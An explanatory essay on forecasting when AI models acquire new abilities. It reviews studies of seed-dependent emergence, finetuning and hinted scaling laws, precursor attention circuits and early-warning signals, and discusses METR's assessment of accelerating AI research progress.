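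Because training many full-sized language models from scratch would have been too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomized the weights in their final layers. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or more. The larger models all scored around 25% or above. The models' overall training loss showed no such split, so no one could have told from it which models had learned to answer the questions.

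Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The successful models had mostly learned to answer in the required format, which is a fairly trivial ability. Learning the format might also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that average benchmark scores depend much less on luck. It compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But models of the same size often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the harder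 benchmarks every model was guessing, so we can't tell from these runs how much the seed matters there.

### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for single abilities in models of the same five sizes, again with ten seeds each. In one test, they gave the model a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply the missing token. At the smaller sizes, some models never learned to do this, but all 20 models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

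The ability appeared abruptly even on a continuous measure. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change took less than 1% of training.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention. A language model contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. To repeat a string, the model needs some heads that attend to the previous token and others that find the token to copy. The experiment had four steps:

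1. Run the first checkpoint that has the ability on the prompt, and record the weights in every head.
2. Run the checkpoint before it on the same prompt, but replace one head's weights with the recorded ones. Leave the rest of the model as it was.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises, and repeat this for each head.
4. Choose the 16 heads with the largest effect and replace all their weights at once.

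The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could apparently do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one where the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

Choosing the heads by their effect on a particular prompt makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a new prompt. But when Baherwani and colleagues compared different prompts for the repetition task, the most important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would.

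The finding may explain why timing depends on luck. A model improves little until its heads reach the right pattern, and its starting values affect how soon that happens. Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern in advance. On one task, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they began learning almost immediately when the researchers pushed the heads towards the right pattern. Larger models may learn earlier because they have more heads, which gives them more chances to reach it.

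This method can't give a warning by itself, because the recorded weights come from a model that already has the ability.

### Smooth odds, uncertain timing

Forecasting an ability whose odds rise gradually resembles forecasting the weather. If 30 of 100 small models learn a task, a researcher can forecast a 30% chance that the next model of that size will learn it, then train another 100 to check whether the forecast was calibrated. If the share rises steadily with size, the researcher can try to extrapolate it to a larger model. Meteorologists similarly run a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions and count the runs that show rain. Seismologists can estimate how often a fault breaks, but they can't rerun it that way.

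Within a single training run, the timing of a new ability is more like that of an earthquake. Two models with the same size and training recipe can acquire an ability at very different points because of small differences in how they started. A developer therefore can't predict from the average when the ability will appear in a particular run.

For any one task, this uncertainty shrinks as models grow, because larger models learn it earlier and more reliably. But even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The abilities that matter most for safety are those that only the largest models are beginning to acquire, so success could be far from certain. Zhao and colleagues note that training models of that size with many different random seeds is prohibitively expensive.

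The models in these experiments are also very small, and the tasks are elementary. The largest model in Baherwani and colleagues' study has 410 million parameters, while GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many. It is therefore unclear whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

A complex ability such as hacking draws on many simpler skills, and how much luck matters depends on how those skills combine. If a model can make up for a missing skill with others, the effects of the seed should partly cancel out, as they do in benchmark averages. If it needs every skill, luck matters more. Suppose an attack requires ten skills, and each appears independently in 90% of training runs. Only 35% of runs would then produce a model with all ten. The other 65% would produce models that fail a test of the whole attack and so seem safe, but many of them would lack only one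 skill, which later training might supply.

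## Can signs of an ability be measured before it appears?

A model that scores zero on a test may lack just one of the required skills or all of them. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by briefly training weak models on the task, giving them part of the answer, and looking inside them for components that the ability will need.

### Finetuning a weaker model

Finetuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it lets weaker models do tasks that would otherwise need a stronger one. They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with checkpoints from throughout each model's training. They described the score on a task as flat at first, then rising once pretraining loss falls below some value E:

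score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score from guessing and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. Finetuning raised E, so models with a higher loss could do the task, and using more examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To forecast when an untuned model would acquire the ability, they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

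Suppose α is 1, models finetuned on 5,000 examples begin to improve at a loss of 2.2, and models finetuned on 500 begin at 2.1. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers E by 0.1, so the law gives 1.9 for a prompt with five examples. The developer can then use an ordinary scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach that loss.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (maths word problems for schoolchildren) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, which all scored at or close to chance, and checked it against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. Next they removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability used 4.3 times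 as much training compute as the best model they needed for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, a forecast made with about a quarter of the compute gives a year's warning. But Snell and colleagues used a generous margin, counting any forecast within 0.1 of the true loss as a success. By the loss formula fitted to DeepMind's training runs, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its value at 10^22 operations takes roughly eight times as much compute. So a forecast made with a quarter of the compute could count as correct and still be off by more than a factor of four in compute. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, although on GSM8K one failed forecast falls between two successful ones.

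Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a benchmark of programming problems called APPS. The three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems. After finetuning the models on different amounts of data, they forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so they couldn't check the forecast. They acknowledge that their method extrapolates much less far than OpenAI did for GPT-4. OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold, but only on problems that small models could sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues also suspect that finetuning will be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

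If a few hundred examples can give a model a dangerous ability, anyone who can finetune that model can already get that ability. The definition of onset in the model allows for extra training, so the model has crossed the threshold even though it still scores zero without finetuning. For a model with downloadable weights, Snell and colleagues' method is therefore partly a forecast and partly a test for an ability that people can already obtain.

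### Giving hints

Instead of changing the model, an evaluator can make the test easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a study from Stanford University published in November 2026, does this in five steps:

1. Collect a correct worked solution for every problem in a benchmark.
2. Create easier versions of the benchmark by giving the model more and more help. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test.
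3. Test several small models at every hint level.
4. Fit a single formula to all the scores.
5. Put the planned model's training compute into the formula and set H to zero.

The Stanford researchers tried three kinds of hint. In truncation, the model is given the first part of the solution and has to finish it. In masking, it is given the whole solution with some words hidden at random. For both, H is the fraction of the solution shown, and the researchers first remove the final answer so that the model can't copy it. The third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a numerical score, called a logit. The researchers add H times the teacher's logits to the small model's, so a higher H gives the teacher more influence.

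Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. More help also had much the same effect as more training compute, which is why one formula can cover both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models too weak to be on the curve yet.

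Suppose F and L are 0, A is 1, and the fitted expression inside σ is 2C + 6H − 47. The formula then gives:

| Training compute | Hint level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 10^20 | 1 | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 10^20 | 0 | 0.09% |
| 10^23 | 0 | 27% |

The first two rows show how much a tenfold increase in compute helps, and the second and third show how much half a solution helps. A forecaster can measure both effects on small models and use them to calculate the last row, even though the unhinted score of the model at 10^20 is too low to give a useful trend.

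The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way, using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, while the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, the researchers predicted this score to within 3 percentage points using only the models trained with at most 10^20 operations. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

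The standard law can also overestimate scores. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a competition maths exam, it predicted a score near 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. The average of the forecasts from truncation and masking was off by 3 points. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished models on GSM8K, AIME and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam.

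Small models' loss on the worked solutions was a poor substitute for hints. The researchers used it to predict GSM8K scores in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The second stage failed because the small models all scored near zero, so the method predicted a score of almost zero for the largest model too.

A thousandfold extrapolation from scores near zero is a large advance on Snell and colleagues' fourfold one, but it comes from one benchmark and one series of models, with a single model at the largest scale. It also depended on having three models, trained with different seeds, at each level of compute below 10^23. With only one model at each level, the average error of forecasts from different starting points rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Developers using the method would have to pay for these repeated training runs, though only at small scale.

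The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero on the original benchmark, because predicting another zero seemed trivial. But a safety forecaster needs these cases to tell how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear.

### Starting one step before the solution

An agent has to use tools, read the results and decide what to do next, often over dozens of steps. A model that has only been pretrained usually can't do this because it hasn't learned to issue commands in the right format, so it scores close to zero on tests for agents, however much it knows about programming.

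Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get around this by letting a stronger model do most of the task. They record the stronger model fixing a software bug, then replay the recording and run the software's tests after every code change. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. The weaker model is given everything before that step, and they measure the probability it assigns to the successful change, whether it can distinguish that change from failed alternatives, and how often it can write a working change itself.

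They applied these measures to ten models straight after pretraining and compared the results with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks that OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.39, so choosing among these models by their HumanEval scores would have tended to favor the weaker ones. An older test of completing code within a large project had a correlation of 0.83. With only ten models, the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 means little.

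The finished models came from different companies with different training methods, which could have affected the order. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the models identical further training, and the order stayed the same.

This method ranks models but gives no date for an ability's arrival. It also relies on recordings from some of the best models of 2026, so in this form it can be used only after some model already has the ability. It could still be useful for models behind the frontier. For example, before a company releases a model's weights, an evaluator could check whether the model seems likely to become a capable hacking agent if someone else trains it further. Yu and colleagues tested only programming, so this use is speculative.

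### A circuit that forms before the ability

The studies so far look at what models produce. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looks inside them for a precursor to one ability, copying a repeated string of tokens. Of the attention heads that copying requires, the one that attends to the previous token tends to form first. Howe tested whether its formation predicts when copying will begin.

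Howe trained 30 small two-layer models, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models began copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training before copying began. The order in which the models formed this head closely matched the order in which they began copying, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

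Training loss, which is much easier to measure, gave exactly the same correlation. But Howe had to choose the best loss threshold with hindsight, and the median warning was only 50 steps. Loss fell sharply because copying had begun to work, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that a signal is useful for forecasting, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time with it.

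Howe also measured false alarms, which studies of warning signs often neglect, by testing 15 models that could never learn to copy. Ten had the normal design but were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for this kind of copying. None of them set off the alarm.

Before the next test, Howe fixed the rule that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right for all 10 new models that were wider and saw less repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Neither test had any false alarms.

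Howe then tried to make the rule fail by designing another language in which the next token depended on the last two, so a previous-token head was useful even without copying. All ten models that could not learn to copy still developed the head and set off the alarm. The simple signal had worked in the original language only because models there had little use for the head except for copying.

A stricter rule fixed this by giving a warning only when the head had formed and the model had also started to do slightly better on repeated text. In the new language, the rule gave no false alarms in the ten models that could not learn to copy. It ranked the ten that did learn in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across both languages, it gave no false alarms in the 33 models that could not learn to copy, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

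The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when the speed of training changed. Halving either the learning rate or the amount of text the model processed at each step made the gap between the alarm and copying 2.3 times longer. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability, however long that took. The new forecast, that copying would begin at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, was right for all five models in another blind test.

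But this interval is wide. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, roughly three quarters of the range in which the original 30 models learned to copy. The five models in the blind test all fell between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval might also have worked.

The precursor also came first in seven series of public models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. After 1 billion tokens of training, an OLMo 2 model already had the previous-token head but could not yet copy. These models are larger and trained on real text, so the order is less likely to be a quirk of Howe's artificial languages. They can't show how well the precursor predicts differences between seeds, because developers rarely publish many runs of the same model.

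Even if the 84% rule held for a dangerous ability in a very large model, the warning would be short. In a training run of 100 days, the warning for an ability that appeared on day 50 would come on day 42. Eight days is enough time to pause the run or schedule extra tests, but not to build new safeguards.

### Warning signs that need no theory of the ability

Howe's method depends on knowing which circuit copying requires, and researchers don't know the required circuit for most abilities. Ecologists and climate scientists with the same problem have looked for warning signs that should appear before many kinds of sudden change.

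The idea behind most of these signs is critical slowing down. Think of a ball at the bottom of a bowl. If someone nudges it, it rolls back quickly when the sides are steep and slowly when they are shallow. In many systems, the approach of a sudden change makes the bowl shallower. A simple model of such a system is

x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. As φ approaches 1, successive values become more alike, and the variance, which is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), grows. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the time that the system takes to recover halfway goes from one step to about 13, and the variance increases nearly eightfold. An observer can measure both effects without knowing the forces that shape the bowl.

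Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that looked for warning signs in real data. About 68% reported success and 3% reported failure. Dakos and colleagues urge caution because most of the studies looked for signs before a change already known to have happened, and journals are less likely to publish failures. Research on earthquake precursors had the same weakness.

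The signs do much worse when the test includes systems that stay stable. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested them on plankton records from nine lakes (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). Of these records, 44 contained the kind of sudden transition that the theory covers and 242 did not. Most of the signs did no better than chance. A machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data, but it also gave a warning for 80% of the records without one. At those rates, about 17% of its warnings would be correct, hardly better than the 15% it would get by warning about every record. Another version of the model, trained on rescaled data, missed about 90% of the transitions.

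Some of these errors come from the theory itself. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signs but never change suddenly. Other systems change without first recovering more slowly from disturbances, because a large random shock pushes them into a new state or because conditions shift too fast for them to keep up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, point out that in a few systems recovery speeds up instead, and that even a correct warning doesn't give the precise time or size of the change.

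Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that a system may have several states it could move into, and that slowing down does not show which one it will reach. Climate scientists also cannot test their methods on past cases of the ocean or ice-sheet collapses they fear from modern warming, since none has happened yet. Lohmann concludes that such predictions first need a very strong theoretical basis. Forecasters of new AI abilities face much the same difficulties. A sign that a model is about to change would be of limited use if it did not show whether the model was about to learn to hack or to write better poetry.

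Howe's own attempt at a general signal failed. Howe tested it on small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, a delayed change called grokking. The signal was a statistical pattern in a network's internal values that could be computed without knowing the task. In early tests it gave a warning 34,200 steps ahead, far earlier than the circuit method. But in a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it gave warnings for networks that never learned the rule. Howe found that it had mostly detected changes the experiment itself made to the training process.

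Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another general signal, a ratio computed from a network's internal values that tracks when organised structure begins to form. Yang reports that the ratio changes earlier than ordinary performance measures do, by many epochs (passes through the training data). This may help developers see whether training is going well, but predicting a dangerous ability would also require knowing which structure is forming and what the model could do with it.

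### What a forecaster has to know already

The methods that worked all started from a named ability, which is not much of an obstacle for the dangers that AI companies already track. Getting the material each method needs is harder. Finetuning requires examples of the task. Hints require worked solutions, and logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher. Yu and colleagues' method needs successful recordings and an automatic check, and Howe's requires knowing how the ability works inside the model.

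A cyber range such as The Last Ones can meet most of these requirements because it has a known sequence of steps and an automatic check. Evaluators could start models of different sizes partway through the attack, measure how often each finishes, and extrapolate to attempts that start from the beginning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggests doing this by replaying part of a successful run, but it did not test hints on any safety evaluation. It estimates that one full attempt by a frontier model costs $3,000 to $5,000. Running five models ten times from each of five starting points would therefore cost at most about $1.3 million, and probably much less, because small models are cheaper to run and attempts that start partway through are shorter.

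Such a forecast could still be too low, because the hints would follow one route through the network and a stronger model might find an easier one. New training methods could also change the relationship between compute and ability, as they did for competition maths.

For biological weapons, the requirements are much harder to meet. Experts could write down the steps of some laboratory procedures, but there is still no adequate benchmark, and a computer can't check whether an experiment would work. Automated AI research has a different problem, because a discovery that nobody has made has no worked solution. Evaluators could use recent discoveries that are not in a model's training data, but they would need new ones for each generation of models. None of these methods can measure an ability that nobody has identified.

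Researchers can do experiments on models that seismologists can't do on a fault. Bletery and Nocquet studied 90 large earthquakes and could not produce more. Howe could train dozens of models, prevent some from learning to copy, and count the false alarms, all on a single consumer graphics card. The Stanford researchers could give the same model the same problem at eleven levels of difficulty. These experiments exposed bad signals within months and let forecasters see progress in models whose scores had not improved.

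So far, measuring early signs has produced good forecasts of models' ability to solve schoolchildren's maths problems and to copy, along with a useful ranking of programming models. In every case that researchers could check, some model already had the ability, so they knew what to look for and had examples of success. A company training its largest model is in a weaker position because it usually has one full-sized run, no otherwise identical model that can't learn the ability, and perhaps no example of the ability in any AI.

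## Do AI forecasters have the data, ensembles and feedback that meteorologists have?

A company can train hundreds of small models, but it can test a forecast about the most capable AI systems only on those systems, and there are few of them. OpenAI's published loss figures cover 13 models in about four years, or roughly three a year. If two rivals each produce as many, forecasters get about ten new cases a year. A weather service that issues one global forecast a day gets more than ten cases in a fortnight.

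### How many cases are independent?

Models from the same company usually share training data, methods and staff, so they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Some points on a chart may even come from the same pretrained model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) points out that two internal Anthropic models on a METR chart have the same dates as public ones. dprkay thinks the internal and public models are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models.

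Companies also keep much of the most useful information private. The training compute of most frontier models is no longer public, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The newest models are often private too. When Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026, the last three points represented unreleased models from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was well ahead of anything the company had released.

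Forecasters can get more data by pooling models from many developers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A single weighted average of the scores, which they interpret as general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more averages, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

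An observational scaling law then has two steps. In the simplest case, with one measure of ability, they are:

ability = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β × ability + α)

Here C is training compute and σ is the S-shaped curve from the work on hints. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all the models at once, including those whose compute is secret.

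In Ruan and colleagues' fits, general ability rises with compute at different rates in different model families. It is 0.52x − 0.92 for Llama 2 and 0.17x − 0.42 for Pythia, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 operations. A Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 operations therefore has an ability of 0.12. If Pythia's line continued that far, a Pythia model would need about 15 times as much compute to match it.

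The method did well on two hard problems. Using only models weaker than the smallest Llama 2, Ruan and colleagues predicted how stronger models would do on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores as an agent. But GPT-4 already existed, and they used its scores on simpler benchmarks as an input. Forecasting an untrained model requires θ and ν for its family, and Pimpale and colleagues point out that these are unknown until someone has tested members of that family.

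Pooling also adds less information than the number of models suggests. With *m* models per family and a correlation of ρ between their errors, *n* models are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, Ruan's 77 models are worth about 25. And the approach assumes that every family has the same relationship between general ability and the score of interest. If a developer trains a model specifically to hack, its hacking score could rise a lot while its general ability hardly changes, and the forecast would be too low.

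### What could serve as an ensemble?

The closest counterpart to a weather ensemble would be many full training runs that differ only in their random seeds, but the cost rules this out. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic put the cost of training Claude Sonnet 3.7 at a few tens of millions of dollars and said future models would be much bigger. At $30 million a run, 50 runs of that early-2025 model would cost $1.5 billion.

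Even if a company paid for an ensemble of training runs, they would all use this year's methods. The runs would show how much results vary by chance, but not what developers will invent next year, which is a larger source of uncertainty for any forecast more than a few months ahead. Comparing several model families helps a little because their developers made different choices, but the comparison still covers only existing methods.

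It takes fewer resources to run several forecasting methods and look at how far they disagree. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Ruan's main average or an Elo rating, which works as in chess and is based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

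They tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each one to older models and predicting newer ones. For the best models at each point in time, the typical errors on six benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through Ruan's main average | 10.5 | 8.2 |

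Release date was a better predictor than compute on two of the three routes. The date has no effect on how a model works, but it reflects both the additional compute and the better methods that newer models benefit from. The ranking is uncertain, because few of the 38 models were the best of their time.

The spread between such methods is a poor measure of uncertainty. All six were based on the same leaderboard and the assumption that past relationships would continue, so a new training method could make all of them wrong in the same direction. Meteorologists can compare their ensemble's spread with thousands of outcomes and widen it if it is too narrow, but AI forecasters have far too few outcomes to do this.

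### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents by predicting Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks). For the first two, they made separate forecasts for their own simple agent, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task, and for the best agents anyone had built. For RE-Bench they used scores from METR, which had made little effort to bring out the models' full ability, so they forecast only what similarly simple agents would achieve. The choice of agent matters a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

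| Benchmark | Simple agents, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Date when best agents reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73, where 1 is expert level | no forecast | no forecast |

The ranges are 95% intervals, as Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the study, gives them.

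The best published score on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was about 81%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, a smaller error than the 9.5 points that was typical for this method in the backtest. On the forecast's curve, which rises from 87% to 90% in about two months, the actual score was roughly three months behind.

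The size of the error is less surprising than the fact that the forecasts were too high. Some of the researchers had expected them to be too low, because they were based almost entirely on models from before developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and longer thinking time. One possible explanation is the assumption that scores can reach 100%. If some of the tasks have faulty tests, the real ceiling is lower, and a curve that rises toward 100% will be too high as scores approach that ceiling. This could have hidden an underestimate of the models' progress.

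The 54% forecast is harder to score because it was for one simple agent. Someone would have to run that agent on the newer models, and a company's headline result can't be used instead. The simple-agent forecast on Cybench has the same problem, and the RE-Bench forecast would need new tests like METR's. On RE-Bench, the 95% interval for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with it.

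One fairly accurate forecast on a software benchmark shows that a simple extrapolation can do reasonably well over 11 months when the benchmark is established, the best models already solve over half of it and many teams publish their scores. That isn't enough to conclude that the method would work for a dangerous capability.

### How quickly do forecasters learn?

Meteorologists can check a forecast for tomorrow within a day. Pimpale and colleagues waited 11 months to check their AI forecast. In 1985, seismologists predicted an earthquake at Parkfield, and it came 19 years later.

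Over ten years, a forecaster who makes one forecast a day gets about 3,650 results, one who makes a forecast every quarter gets 40, and a seismologist who studies a single fault may get none. The number of results limits what each can learn about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of ten independent events, anywhere from one to five of them could easily happen, so ten results can't distinguish this forecaster from one whose probabilities are far too high or too low. With 1,000 such events, the share that happened would almost certainly be between 27% and 33%.

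AI forecasters could try to speed this up by predicting many benchmarks for each new model, but Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would help less than the number of forecasts implies. If one general ability explains most of the variation in scores, a forecaster who overestimates that ability in a new model will be wrong about most of the benchmarks at once. Fifty such forecasts might be only as informative as a few independent ones.

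The tests also stop showing which model is better, or how fast models are improving, once the best ones score near 100%. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce the results of published research using the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark 15 months later. A forecaster who made one prediction a quarter could check about five predictions against such a test before needing a new one.

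Evaluators can add harder tasks, but long tasks are expensive to calibrate because measuring time horizons requires knowing how long each task takes a person. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval was still very wide. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. A few months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR described as near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure.

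Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Without tests that are hard enough, companies may have to rely on weaker evidence. A post in *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic report in which all the company's tests of AI research ability were nearly saturated. In the same report, employees' median estimate was that AI had doubled their output. The post questions these estimates because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

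Elo ratings don't saturate, since a better model can always beat the current best. But a rating only compares a model with the others in the pool, so it doesn't show whether the model can carry out an attack.

For some thresholds, forecasters may not get a clear result to score their forecasts against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had forecast the date of that crossing would still not know how to score the forecast.

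### When the pace changes

Past weather records stay useful for decades because the physics doesn't change, but the trend in AI ability over time can change within a year.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

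The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. In October 2025, someone extending the old trend would have expected a 29-point gain to take about 23 months, but it took 12.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. With other reasonable choices, METR estimated rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. At those rates, a threshold another 29 points away would take between 8 and 21 months to reach. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times the old rate. METR suggests that earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

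METR had stronger evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of it, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that figure, so they must decide how much to trust METR's judgment. Private data affected even the public estimate, which rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added internal models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

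The cause matters for forecasting because, if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace could keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year, proposes a less dramatic explanation in a comment on METR's findings. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and was then steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-time boost from the same kind of training a year later. On this view the new pace is faster but constant, and a straight line drawn from late 2025 would be a good forecast.

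This explanation fits the public scores fairly well, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. But METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. I would not rule out a mixture of the two explanations.

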